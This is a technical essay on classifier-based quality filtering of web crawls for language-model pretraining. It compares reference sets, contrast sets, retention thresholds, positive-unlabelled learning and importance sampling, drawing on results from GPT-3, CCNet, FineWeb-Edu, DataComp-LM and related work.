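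GPT-3's rule gives a thoughtful forum post and a page of spam the same 1 in 512 chance of being kept if both score 0. It also discards many documents that the classifier scores highly. Suppose that 950,000 of a million documents score 0 and the other 50,000 score 0.9. A hard cutoff at 0.5 would keep all 50,000 high scorers. GPT-3's rule would keep about 21,200 of them, along with 1,860 of the low scorers, which would make up 8 per cent of the result. OpenAI could do without the discarded high scorers because GPT-3's training run used less than half of the filtered crawl.

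The filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or just over 1 per cent. Brown and colleagues report that the sampling helped models predict a range of text from outside the training distribution, but they give no figures. Besides using the reference set to train the filter, they trained GPT-3 directly on much of it, going through Wikipedia 3.4 times and an expanded WebText 2.9 times.

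### Perplexity and Wikipedia's sources

Perplexity scoring needs no contrast set. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages and measured how well it predicted crawled pages. Each model estimates the probability of a token from the four tokens before it. If it gives the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

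exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/200 has a perplexity of 200. Lower perplexity means the text is closer to Wikipedia. Perplexity depends only on how probable the page is under the reference set, whereas the density ratio also depends on how probable it is under the crawl.

Perplexities aren't comparable between languages, partly because some Wikipedias are much larger than others. The English model was trained on over forty times as much text as the Gujarati one. Wenzek and colleagues therefore set separate thresholds for each language, dividing its pages into three equal parts called head, middle and tail.

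The researchers tested the parts by training word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers, and using them to answer analogy questions. In English, vectors trained on the head answered 77.9 per cent correctly, compared with 74.2 per cent for the middle and 62.0 per cent for the tail. They also trained BERT, an early language model, on either Wikipedia or the head of the crawl, and tested it on a reasoning task in four languages. BERT averaged 75.9 per cent when trained on the head and 72.6 per cent when trained on Wikipedia. In English, where the two corpora were roughly similar in size, training on the head still gave a score 2.2 points higher. Text selected for its likeness to Wikipedia can evidently be more useful than Wikipedia itself, perhaps because it covers more kinds of writing.

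As intended, well-written journalism mostly landed in the head and keyword lists scored badly. But the tail also held good text whose vocabulary differed from Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and jargon-heavy specialist forums. Wenzek and colleagues therefore published all three parts and deleted nothing based on the score.

Later users of the same pipeline were less cautious. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, used it to filter out low-quality pages for Meta's first LLaMA models, then trained their own classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia articles cite as sources from random pages. They discarded any page that the classifier did not label as a source.

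The pages that Wikipedia cites are ordinary web pages, such as news reports and government documents. With these as the reference set, a classifier can't succeed merely by recognising the layout and tone of an encyclopedia, as it could with Wikipedia articles. But the cited pages still reflect the interests of Wikipedia's editors. Subjects that Wikipedia covers thinly have few cited pages, and recipes and personal stories are seldom cited. Touvron and colleagues don't report how much the classifier helped, but they found that mixing differently processed versions of Common Crawl improved their models, so they added the rule-filtered C4.

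### From trusted texts to a written standard

Penedo and colleagues, at the AI company Hugging Face, used written instructions instead of a reference set to define quality. They asked the large language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from FineWeb, their English web corpus of 15 trillion tokens, on a scale from 0 to 5. The model awarded points for each criterion and added them up, which worked better than the other prompt formats they tried.

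To score the rest of the corpus, they trained a small model to imitate these ratings. An existing network converts each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear regression predicts the rating from the embedding. They trained the regression on 410,000 of the rated pages and held back the rest for testing. They rounded the predictions to whole numbers and kept pages that scored at least 3, so a prediction of just over 2.5 was enough. On the held-back pages, the regression's F1 at this threshold was 82 per cent. That figure measures agreement with Llama and doesn't show whether Llama's ratings were right.

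Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours, and filtering by score kept 1.3 trillion tokens, just under 9 per cent of the dataset. Training 1.7-billion-parameter models on this subset, FineWeb-Edu, instead of on the same number of tokens from FineWeb raised accuracy from 33 to 37 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and from 46 to 57 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions.

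A written standard is easier to adjust than a reference set. Penedo and colleagues worried that Llama would favour highly technical pages, such as research abstracts, so they told it to focus on primary and middle-school knowledge. With a reference set, they would have had to find different texts. A written standard can also describe a kind of page for which no trusted collection exists.

The FineWeb-Edu filter is still a positive filter, so it removes even a well-written film review or short story that scores low for educational value. Penedo and colleagues compared the topics of 50,000 pages from each corpus and found that the filter strongly favoured education and history over business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb was still better at predicting Reddit posts, tweets in African American English and most broad collections of web text, while the model trained on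 FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code. The gains on MMLU and ARC are real, but those tests measure the kind of knowledge that the filter selects for.

The filter still selects pages partly by their resemblance to highly rated pages, because the small model learns only what those pages have in common. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that this includes their style.

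### Comparing the scorers

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the models and training methods differ along with the filters. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) removed this problem by fixing the training recipe and changing only the data. Its main measure, CORE, averages 22 tasks after rescaling each one so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. For example, 62.5 per cent accuracy on a multiple-choice test with four options per question becomes a score of 50.

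DataComp-LM started with a pool of web pages that had already been filtered with heuristic rules and deduplicated, following the approach used for the RefinedWeb corpus. It tested each filtering method separately on this pool by training models of 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens. EXTENDED in the table is the same kind of average as CORE, but over all 53 of the paper's evaluation tasks.

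| Method added to the rules | How it selects pages | CORE | EXTENDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps the whole pool | 27.5 | 14.6 |
| PageRank | Top fifth by links to the website | 26.1 | 12.9 |
| Semantic deduplication | Drops pages close in meaning to others | 27.1 | 13.8 |
| Classifier on embeddings | Resemblance to a reference set | 27.2 | 14.0 |
| AskLLM | A language model's "yes" to a question about suitability | 28.6 | 14.3 |
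| Perplexity | Predictability under a model trained on Wikipedia, books and papers | 29.0 | 15.0 |
| Top-*k* average logits | The same model's confidence in its likeliest words | 29.2 | 14.7 |
| fastText classifier | Resemblance to instruction answers and ELI5 posts | 30.2 | 15.4 |

The best filter, fastText, is also one of the simplest. It gives every word and every pair of neighbouring words a short list of numbers, averages them over the document, and feeds the average to a linear classifier. It improved on the unfiltered pool by 2.7 points. AskLLM gained only 1.1 points, although it uses a model with 7 billion parameters to process up to the first 1,024 tokens of every page. The classifier on embeddings did slightly worse than no filter, even though embeddings should in principle capture meaning better than word pairs do.

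The small gaps in this table are less reliable than the large ones. Li, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't adequately measure how much scores vary between repeated runs, so fastText's one-point lead over average logits could partly be luck. They also spent most of their effort on tuning fastText, and the other methods might have improved with as much tuning. PageRank's failure looks more reliable, because when they divided the pool into fifths by PageRank and trained a model on each, all five models scored below the 27.8 of a model trained on a random sample of the whole pool.

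### Choosing the reference set

Li, Fang and colleagues next used the same fastText method but varied the reference set. They trained each classifier on 200,000 reference documents and 200,000 random pages from an earlier version of the pool. They then kept the top-scoring 10 per cent of documents and trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens.

| Reference set | CORE | MMLU | EXTENDED |
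|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction answers and ELI5 posts | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4 | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 | 18.7 |

OpenWebText2 is an open imitation of WebText, so the reference set in the second row approximates GPT-3's. That row doesn't test GPT-3's sampling rule, because all four filters used a hard cutoff.

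Half of the winning set came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers made for training chat assistants. The other half came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Li, Fang and colleagues joined each question to its highest-voted answer and kept the pair only if the answer scored at least 5 and the post had at least three comments. They wanted well-written text on as many topics as possible.

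Another experiment in the same paper includes a model trained on the pool without any quality classifier, which scored 38.3 on CORE. The settings are presumably identical, because a filtered model in that experiment has the same CORE and MMLU scores as the winner here. The classifiers trained on Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and the GPT-3-like mixture therefore produced worse models than using no classifier. The best and worst reference sets differ by 6.3 points, more than twice the 2.7 points that the best filter gained over the unfiltered pool. With a higher learning rate, the best filter's gain rose to 4.4 points on CORE, and MMLU went from 25.5 per cent, close to guessing, to 38.3.

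Question-and-answer text may work best because the tests consist of questions, but leaked test questions don't explain the gains on MMLU or HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Li, Fang and colleagues removed the questions from both tests that they found in the filtered corpus, and the retrained model did slightly better on both. The gains could still come from a more general likeness between the selected pages and the tests. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the classifier's "quality score" as a measure of resemblance to instruction and question-answer text. Such a score may be less useful to a designer who wants a model to write fiction than to one who wants it to answer questions.

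Small differences in preparation can also mislead a classifier. About 90 per cent of Wikipedia articles contain a heading "See also" or "References", and a classifier could learn to look for those headings and ignore the prose, so Li, Fang and colleagues deleted them. Similarly, if the software that extracts text from web pages leaves menus and cookie notices in the contrast set, a classifier may learn to detect those. Li, Fang and colleagues suspect they benefited from using a stricter extractor for the contrast set than for the pool. Adding word pairs to single words raised CORE from 40.0 to 41.0 but lowered EXTENDED from 22.1 to 21.4.

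### Choosing the contrast set

Most random crawl pages are easy to tell from good prose. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) points out that a classifier trained with them as negative examples learns to recognise advertisements, menus and broken formatting. That helps with a raw crawl, but once heuristic rules have removed such pages, the harder task is to separate useful text from fluent text with little content. In the study, replacing the random pages with more ambiguous ones consistently improved performance.

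The contrast set should therefore resemble the text that the classifier will have to sort. Li, Fang and colleagues, for example, took their contrast pages from a pool that had already passed the rule-based filters. But contrast pages that are harder to tell apart from the reference texts are also more likely to be good pages labelled as bad.

### How much to keep

Li, Fang and colleagues used percentiles instead of a fixed score, so they could choose the size of the result directly. With instruction answers and ELI5 posts as the reference set, stricter selection gave a better CORE score:

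| Documents kept | CORE | MMLU | EXTENDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| Top 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
| Top 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |

On the broader EXTENDED average, 10 and 15 per cent are nearly equal. At 20 per cent, CORE is only 0.4 points above the unfiltered pool's 38.3, so nearly all of the filter's benefit on CORE depends on a stricter cutoff.

Keeping 10 per cent isn't always best. For French and Spanish, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* found that keeping 15 per cent gave better overall results, and it recommends tuning the rate for each language. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) goes further, finding pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality data.

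Giving documents more than one way to pass also loosens a positive filter. *FLUX* uses two fastText classifiers, one of them from DataComp-LM, and keeps a document if either score is high enough, which reduces the dependence on a single reference set. Of five pairs of thresholds, the best kept 26.9 per cent of tokens and averaged 50.65 per cent on the paper's tests. The other four averaged between 50.12 and 50.28. *FLUX* presents this as confirmation that keeping more text doesn't produce a better model, but one of the lower-scoring pairs kept almost the same amount, 26.4 per cent, with a different balance between the two classifiers. The differences in score are also small, so the comparison provides little evidence about the best retention rate.

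### Human judgments of quality

If people could recognise good training text, their judgments would be an inexpensive way to check a scorer before training a model. Li, Fang and colleagues asked 16 graduate students and professors in AI to label 499 random documents as good or bad for training. The annotators had instructions, examples and a list of the tasks the model should do well on. Three people judged each document. Any two of them agreed 71 per cent of the time on average, and all three agreed on 281 documents.

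The researchers compared each filter's agreement with these labels to the CORE score of a model trained on its output. They measured agreement as the chance that a filter ranks a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. AskLLM had the highest agreement, at about 82 per cent, but its model scored only about 28.5 on CORE. Several fastText filters led to scores above 31, although the best and worst fastText filters both had agreement of about 73 per cent. The researchers found no clear relationship between agreement and CORE score, even when they used only the 281 documents with unanimous labels.

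The sample is small, and three experts often disagree on the labels, which makes them a poor standard. Even so, the result is a reason not to choose a filter by how good its selections look. Li, Fang and colleagues suggest that people may pick documents that are individually good but too alike. Someone judging one page at a time cannot tell whether the corpus already holds many similar pages.

### Testing reference texts by training on them

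If neither reputation nor human judgment reliably identifies a good reference set, a designer can test the candidates by training a language model on them. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on small language models for phones and other personal devices, describes a relatively quick way to do this. The MiniCPM team assumed that text that improves a language model will also provide good training examples for a quality classifier.

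The team considers 100 billion tokens the minimum for a reliable comparison when training a model of 1 billion parameters from scratch, which takes about 1,200 GPU hours. They instead trained one such model on 1.1 trillion tokens and reused it for every test. In each test, they continued its training on another 10 billion tokens, 30 per cent from the candidate text and 70 per cent from the usual mixture. They compared the result with a model that had continued on the usual mixture alone. Each test took about 110 GPU hours.

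The candidates that passed included OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5, the two sources in DataComp-LM's winning set. The others were pages that a language model had rated above 4, real teaching materials, textbook-style text written by language models, and selected web pages. The team drew the English contrast set from five corpora, including FineWeb, C4 and the Pile, and reports that this variety helped the classifier handle unfamiliar kinds of text.

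They then trained a fastText classifier and improved it in rounds, training each new version on documents that the previous one had sorted into good and bad. This can also reinforce a classifier's mistakes, so they ran the same 110-hour test on the filtered text. This second test matters because their assumption could fail. For instance, mathematics textbooks might improve a model but teach a classifier to pick any page with equations on it.

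The final selection used the default cutoff of 0.5, without tuning. fastText is estimated to need under 1,000 hours to score 15 trillion tokens on a server with 80 processors and no GPUs, compared with about 6,000 GPU hours for a classifier like FineWeb-Edu's.

The team trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens from each of FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and UltraFineWeb, the team's own selection from FineWeb.

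| Test | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | UltraFineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 28.8 | 31.8 | 32.2 |
| ARC, harder questions | 25.2 | 34.6 | 35.7 |
| CommonSenseQA | 34.3 | 31.5 | 36.5 |
| HellaSwag | 42.9 | 42.2 | 42.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 73.3 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Average of nine tests | 42.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 |

FineWeb-Edu did worse than plain FineWeb on five of the nine tests, all of them about common sense or everyday situations. UltraFineWeb did worse than plain FineWeb only on HellaSwag, and by just 0.15 points. These results are consistent with the idea that a varied reference set avoids some of the losses from a purely educational standard. But we can't tell from them how much testing the candidate texts contributed, because UltraFineWeb and FineWeb-Edu differ in their reference texts, contrast sets and types of classifier.

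## What each filter assumes about unlabelled text

Training a positive filter usually involves using random crawl pages as the bad examples, although nobody has read them and some are certainly good. The usual justification is that good pages are rare enough to ignore. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* explicitly assumes that a random sample of the web corpus FineWeb2 is mostly boilerplate, informal prose or noise. This is partly an estimate of how common good pages are and partly a judgement of taste, because plenty of informal prose is good text.

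### Positive-unlabelled learning

*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) describes the same problem in a biological database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. A classifier could find more proteins that belong in the database, but there are no recorded examples of proteins that don't. Biologists could only offer all other proteins as negative examples, and these would include the ones the classifier is meant to find. Elkan and Noto had 4,906 unlisted records from a general protein database, and manual checks showed that 348 of them, or 7 per cent, belonged in the specialised one.

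The protein database and the web filter are both cases of positive-unlabelled learning. Bekker and Davis (2018) survey the field in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They call treating everything unlabelled as negative the most naive assumption, but say people often make it because it lets them use ordinary classifiers.

The wrong labels do surprisingly little damage if the labelled examples are a random sample of all the positive ones. For a web filter, this means that every good text has the same chance of being in the reference set, whatever its subject or style. Let *q* be the share of the crawl that is good. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a document *x* is good:

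P(good | *x*) = *q* × P(*x* | good) / P(*x* | crawl)

If the reference set is a random sample of good text, P(*x* | good) equals P(*x* | reference). The fraction is then the density ratio *r*, which is how much more probable the document is under the reference set than under the crawl, and

P(good | *x*) = *q* × *r*

A classifier trained on equal numbers of reference texts and crawl pages estimates something else, the chance that *x* came from the reference set:

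*s* = *r* / (1 + *r*)

Both quantities rise with *r*, so the classifier ranks documents correctly despite its wrong labels. Keeping the top-scoring 10 per cent would therefore give the same documents as ranking by a perfect estimate of quality.

The score is not the probability that a page is good. No page can be more than 100 per cent likely to be good, so *r* can't exceed 1/*q* and *s* can't exceed 1/(1 + *q*). If half the crawl is good, a page that is certain to be good scores 0.67. A page that scores 0.5 has an *r* of 1, so its chance of being good is *q*, the same as for a page picked at random. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) warns that the bias is worst when the unlabelled data contain many positive examples.

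The formula *q* × *s*/(1 − *s*) would turn the score back into a probability, but nobody knows *q*. Elkan and Noto could estimate the equivalent share because they assumed a single sample in which some of the positives were labelled. A web filter uses two separate samples, and Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk (2023), in *Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data*, explain why the difference matters. In a single sample, labelling removes positives from the unlabelled part, whereas a crawl still contains its full share of good text. Methods designed for one arrangement can do much worse in the other. With two samples, the data can only give an upper limit on *q*, which is 1 divided by the largest value of *s*/(1 − *s*).

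A filter that keeps a fixed percentage of documents doesn't need *q*, because it uses only the ranking. But the quality of the ranking depends on the classifier's estimates, and Bekker and Davis note in their survey that a classifier can give too much importance to a positive example labelled as negative.

### A worked example

Suppose that a crawl contains four kinds of page and that the classifier can identify only a page's kind. For the last column, suppose also that 5 per cent of the crawl is good.

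| Kind of page | Share of reference set | Share of crawl | Ratio *r* | Score *s* | Implied share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic | 60% | 5% | 12 | 0.92 | 60% |
| News | 28% | 25% | 1.12 | 0.53 | 5.6% |
| Forum | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.50 | 5% |
| Spam | 2% | 60% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.2% |

A filter that keeps the top 10 per cent of the crawl includes all the encyclopedic pages, which make up 5 per cent of the crawl, and the other half of what it keeps is news. It keeps no forum pages, although they make up a tenth of both the reference set and the crawl. Forum pages would enter the corpus only if the designer kept more than 30 per cent.

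News ranks above forum pages, with a ratio of 1.12 against 1, but a small change in the reference set would reverse that order. If 4 per cent of the reference set moved from news to forum pages, leaving 24 per cent news and 14 per cent forum pages, the ratios would become 0.96 and 1.4. Forum pages would then replace news as half of the top 10 per cent, and the other half would still be encyclopedic pages.

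We can also use the table to check the random-sample assumption. The largest ratio is 12, so under that assumption *q* can be at most one-twelfth, or 8.3 per cent. If a fifth of the crawl is good, this reference set is not a random sample of good text.

### When the reference set is not a random sample

The method implies that only 5 per cent of forum pages are good. Suppose someone reads a random sample of them and finds that 40 per cent are good, and that the other figures in the last column are correct. A crawl of a million pages then contains 30,000 good encyclopedic pages and 40,000 good forum pages. The reference set contains six times as much encyclopedic text as forum text, so a good encyclopedic page was eight times as likely as a good forum page to be represented in it.

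The filter keeps 50,000 encyclopedic pages and 50,000 news pages, of which 32,800 are good. Keeping forum pages instead of news would have raised the number of good pages to 50,000. A better classifier or a larger crawl wouldn't fix this, because the classifier has estimated the ratios correctly. An *r* of 1 might mean that good forum pages are rare, or that they are common but the people who compiled the reference set seldom chose them, and the data are the same in both cases.

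Wikipedia isn't a random sample of good writing, because it leaves out whole genres. *Document Set Expansion with Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) describes a similar bias in searches for more documents on a topic, where experts start from documents that reflect what they already know.

Bekker and Davis's survey covers the case where borderline examples are less likely to be labelled than obvious ones. The ranking stays correct despite this bias if a text's chance of selection depends only on how clearly good it is. A designer can therefore be as strict as they like about quality when choosing reference texts, but choosing them by something else, such as genre, can distort the ranking.

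With biased selection, the formula needs another factor:

P(good | *x*) = *q* × *r* × *c*/*e*

Here *e* is the chance that a good text like *x* gets into the reference set, and *c* is the average of that chance over all good texts. For the forum pages, *q* is now 8.5 per cent and *c*/*e* is 4.7, and multiplying them gives the correct 40 per cent.

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) weights the training data using *e*, the chance that a positive example is selected for labelling. A labelled example with a one-in-eight chance of selection represents eight positive examples, seven of them hidden among the unlabelled ones. With the true values of *e*, this weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the classifier's errors.

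The same researchers show that *e* can't be estimated from the data unless selection depends on fewer features than quality does. If it depended only on genre, for example, a designer could treat each genre as a separate problem, with its reference texts as a random sample. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, tested a method of this kind and found that classifiers did worse when trained on the false assumption that selection was random. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* says that current methods must either estimate *e* or make overly restrictive assumptions about selection. None of this helps with a genre that is missing from the reference set, because there are no examples to give extra weight to, so the designer has to find some good ones.

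The choice of contrast pages can make the bias worse. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* used pages that a preliminary classifier had scored between the 50th and 75th percentiles as its more ambiguous contrast pages. In the worked example, that slice is 40 per cent spam, 40 per cent forum pages and 20 per cent news. With these pages as the contrast, the ratio for news rises from 1.12 to 1.4, while the ratio for forum pages falls from 1 to 0.25. This helps if most forum pages are empty chatter, but it worsens the bias if 40 per cent of them are good.

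Many methods in the positive-unlabelled literature first look for "reliable negatives", the unlabelled examples least like the positive ones, and leave doubtful examples out of the first round of training. On a web crawl, this would mean using obvious spam as negatives and leaving forum pages unlabelled. The labels would be more reliable, but the classifier would not be trained to distinguish good prose from dull prose.

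### Importance sampling

A threshold isn't the only way to use the density ratio. In importance sampling, the designer draws documents at random with probabilities proportional to *r*. Multiplying each kind's share of the crawl by its ratio gives its share of the reference set, so the result has the same mix as the reference set. This table compares it with thresholds of different strictness:

| Kind of page | Reference set | Top 10% | Top 7% | Top 5% | Importance sampling, keeping 5% |
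|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic | 60% | 50% | 71% | 100% | 60% |
| News | 28% | 50% | 29% | 0% | 28% |
| Forum | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Spam | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Importance sampling keeps some forum pages, but also some spam, because the reference set contains a little spam. It can also run out of material, since keeping 10 per cent of this crawl with the same mix as the reference set would require more encyclopedic pages than the crawl contains.

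*Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to pretraining with a method called DSIR. DSIR hashes the words and word pairs of each document into 10,000 slots and counts how often each slot occurs in the reference set and in the raw data. From these frequencies it calculates each document's probability under the reference set and divides it by the document's probability under the raw data. It then draws documents without replacement, weighted by this ratio. Selecting 100 million documents from the Pile took 4.5 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores.

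They trained BERT-sized models on text selected from the Pile, with Wikipedia and books as the reference set, and tested them on GLUE, a group of language-understanding tasks:

| Selection method | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| DSIR | 82.3 |
| Classifier with a hard cutoff | 81.5 |
| DSIR's ratios with a hard cutoff | 81.4 |
| Random selection | 80.3 |
| Classifier with GPT-3's sampling rule | 79.9 |

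Using the same ratios as weights instead of a cutoff added 0.9 points. The result is less reliable because about three-quarters of DSIR's lead over random selection came from two of the eight tasks, which also varied most between repeated runs. Xie and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's rule did badly because the Pile had already been filtered with a similar classifier.

*Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling* (Grangier, Fan et al., 2024) uses clusters instead of word counts. Its method, CRISP, groups crawled passages by meaning, usually into about 260,000 clusters, and counts how much of the reference set falls into each one. During training, it samples clusters in proportion to their share of the reference set, then picks a random crawled passage from each sampled cluster. The method assumes that reference texts and crawled texts in the same cluster are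 interchangeable. It can therefore match a reference set's topics closely, but it is no more likely to select a well-written passage on football than a poor one in the same cluster.

The goal was to train specialist models, and CRISP did this better than a classifier with a threshold. A model trained on text chosen to resemble medical papers predicted 97.3 per cent of those papers better than an ordinary model did, but it did worse on 95.9 per cent of general web text.

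### Why a threshold can beat a faithful copy

Importance sampling reproduces the reference set's mix, while a threshold distorts it. Nait Saada and colleagues (ICML 2026) found that the distortion often helps. If the reference set were exactly what a model should learn from, importance sampling ought to beat a threshold.

A density-ratio filter divides a document's probability under the reference set by its probability under the crawl, so it can reject a document that closely resembles the reference set if the crawl is full of similar pages. DSIR, which uses importance sampling, calculates the same ratio but samples documents in proportion to it, whereas the filter applies a cutoff. It is therefore a little misleading to describe importance sampling as ranking documents only by their probability under the reference set.

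The cutoff amounts to reweighting the reference set. If a filter keeps documents whose ratio is at least τ, the density of the filtered text is

*p*(filtered) = *w* × *p*(reference)

where *w* is zero below the cutoff and proportional to 1/*r* above it. In the worked example, keeping the top 10 per cent multiplies the share of news by 1.8 and the share of encyclopedic text by 0.83, and removes everything else. The texts that gain most are therefore those that only just passed, though as the cutoff rises, fewer and fewer kinds pass at all.

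A stricter filter can therefore select a mix of pages that is less like the reference set it was trained to recognise. In the example, 58 per cent of the unfiltered crawl would have to be replaced with other kinds of page to match the reference set's mix. Keeping only the top 7 per cent of pages lowers that figure to 12 per cent, but keeping only the top 5 per cent, which are all encyclopedic, raises it to 40 per cent.

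Nait Saada and colleagues saw a similar pattern in trained models. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, with classifiers trained on five different reference sets, and trained models of 350 million parameters on selections of varying strictness from each classifier. They measured the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions, and their loss on the reference set, meaning how badly they predicted its text. Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, but it fell at the strictest settings when the reference set was mathematical web pages. With four of the five reference sets, the loss fell at first and then rose. With two of those four, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. With the fifth set, which was made of ARC-Easy questions, accuracy and loss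 both kept improving.

To explain the curve, they divided one reference set, KnowledgePile, into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring part and much worse at predicting the bottom one. Averaging these opposite trends produces the U shape. The classifier in effect filtered the reference set too, dropping the parts that looked most like ordinary web pages. The parts it scored highly were also closer to the ARC-Easy questions. A 1.3-billion-parameter model improved on ARC-Easy after further training on the top tenth of KnowledgePile, but not after the same amount of training on the whole set.

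They then compared the threshold filter with CRISP. With OpenOrca, a collection of instruction answers, as the reference set, CRISP produced models that predicted OpenOrca better, but the threshold filter gave better accuracy on the test questions. With ARC-Easy itself as the reference set, CRISP was better on both measures. Copying the reference set faithfully seems to make more sense when it is the task itself than when it only stands in for quality. Xie and colleagues' results partly support this. When they used text from the task itself as the reference set, a selection's closeness to it correlated strongly with the model's score (0.82 across eight selection methods). But their GLUE result is evidence against this, since sampling beat a cutoff when Wikipedia and books were the stand-in. This may be because they selected from the Pile, which contained less rubbish for a cutoff to remove.

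Nait Saada and colleagues claim that filtered web text can be better training data than the reference set itself, even when there is plenty of reference text. No trusted collection was large enough to test this directly, so they made one by using OpenOrca to select the top 20 per cent of the crawl, which they called their high-quality set. They then trained a second classifier to recognise that set and kept the top 1 per cent of what it selected. A model trained on this smaller selection reached 53.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.1 per cent for one trained on the high-quality set.

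This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the "high-quality set" was a fifth of a web crawl, so the experiment mainly shows that strict filtering beat loose filtering. Wenzek and colleagues came closer to testing the claim in an earlier comparison, where BERT did better when trained on the crawled pages most like Wikipedia than on Wikipedia itself.

### Removing bad text or matching the test

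Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that designers should use a positive filter to remove bad text at scale, not to select a tiny "golden" subset. Used that way, it works much like a negative filter, but nobody has to define the bad text, because the classifier finds whatever is common in the crawl and rare in the reference set.

How closely a positive filter resembles a negative one depends on the threshold. In the worked example, a positive filter that keeps 40 per cent removes all the spam and nothing else, as a perfect negative filter for spam would. One that keeps 10 per cent also removes every forum page and four-fifths of the news.

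Some of the gain from strict filtering must come from the text it selects, not just from removing bad text. If removal explained the whole gain, accuracy should level off once most of the bad text was gone. In Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments, accuracy generally kept rising as the filter became stricter. The same was true in the DataComp-LM experiments, even though rules had already cleaned the pool.

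A filter may favour text that resembles the benchmark tests. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) ranked documents only by how much each brought a corpus's word frequencies closer to those of seven benchmark tests. They trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on the top 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent of DataComp-LM's corpus, using the same number of tokens each time. Average accuracy on the seven tests rose with each smaller subset, by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit improvement in the match. Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend, although their vocabulary overlapped heavily with that of the seven.

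Kim and colleagues' ranking uses the tests directly, so it doesn't prove that ordinary quality classifiers work the same way. But Nait Saada and colleagues also found that stricter filtering moved the selected text towards common benchmarks, and that different reference sets favoured different tests. Elsewhere they say that this kind of filter should be seen only as a way to align better with evaluations, which seems to conflict with the claim that it works by removing noise. Both effects are probably real, with noise removal mattering more at loose thresholds and resemblance to the tests mattering more at strict ones.

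Another of their experiments supports this reading. They reasoned that a model trained on clean text should predict even dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling the tokens in some documents, but not consistently when they ranked text by classifier score. Models trained on middle-scoring text predicted the bottom 30 per cent better than models trained on the bottom 30 per cent itself, as one would expect if it were noise. But they also predicted the top 5 per cent better than models trained on the top 5 per cent, possibly because middle-scoring text is more varied.

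OpenOrca's texts are shorter than most web pages, and a classifier trained to recognise them gave high scores to short documents. Raising the minimum length of the OpenOrca texts didn't remove this bias, which disappeared only when Nait Saada and colleagues chose crawl pages of similar length for the contrast set.

Most of these results come from models with 350 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens, with ARC-Easy as the main test. The link between the U-shaped loss and the mix of text also assumes a model that reproduces its training text perfectly, which a small model can't do. The researchers chose settings that never forced them to repeat text, but a developer may have to repeat it when training a large model on 1 per cent of a crawl. After allowing for noise, they found no clear relationship between the best retention rate and the amount of computing. The density-ratio argument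 doesn't depend on model size, but it is still unknown how large each effect would be in a large model tested on writing or conversation.

### Harm classifiers trained against the crawl

A negative filter can also be trained on unlabelled text. A designer with a collection of harmful pages but no matching collection of harmless ones can use random crawl pages as the harmless examples, even though a few of those will be harmful.

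Elkan and Noto's result applies here with "harmful" in place of "good". If a share *h* of the crawl is harmful and the known harmful pages are a random sample of all harmful pages, a page's chance of being harmful is *h* × *r*. Wrong labels matter less than in a positive filter because harmful pages are rare. If *h* is 1 per cent, about 1,000 of 100,000 contrast pages are mislabelled, and the highest possible score is 0.99.

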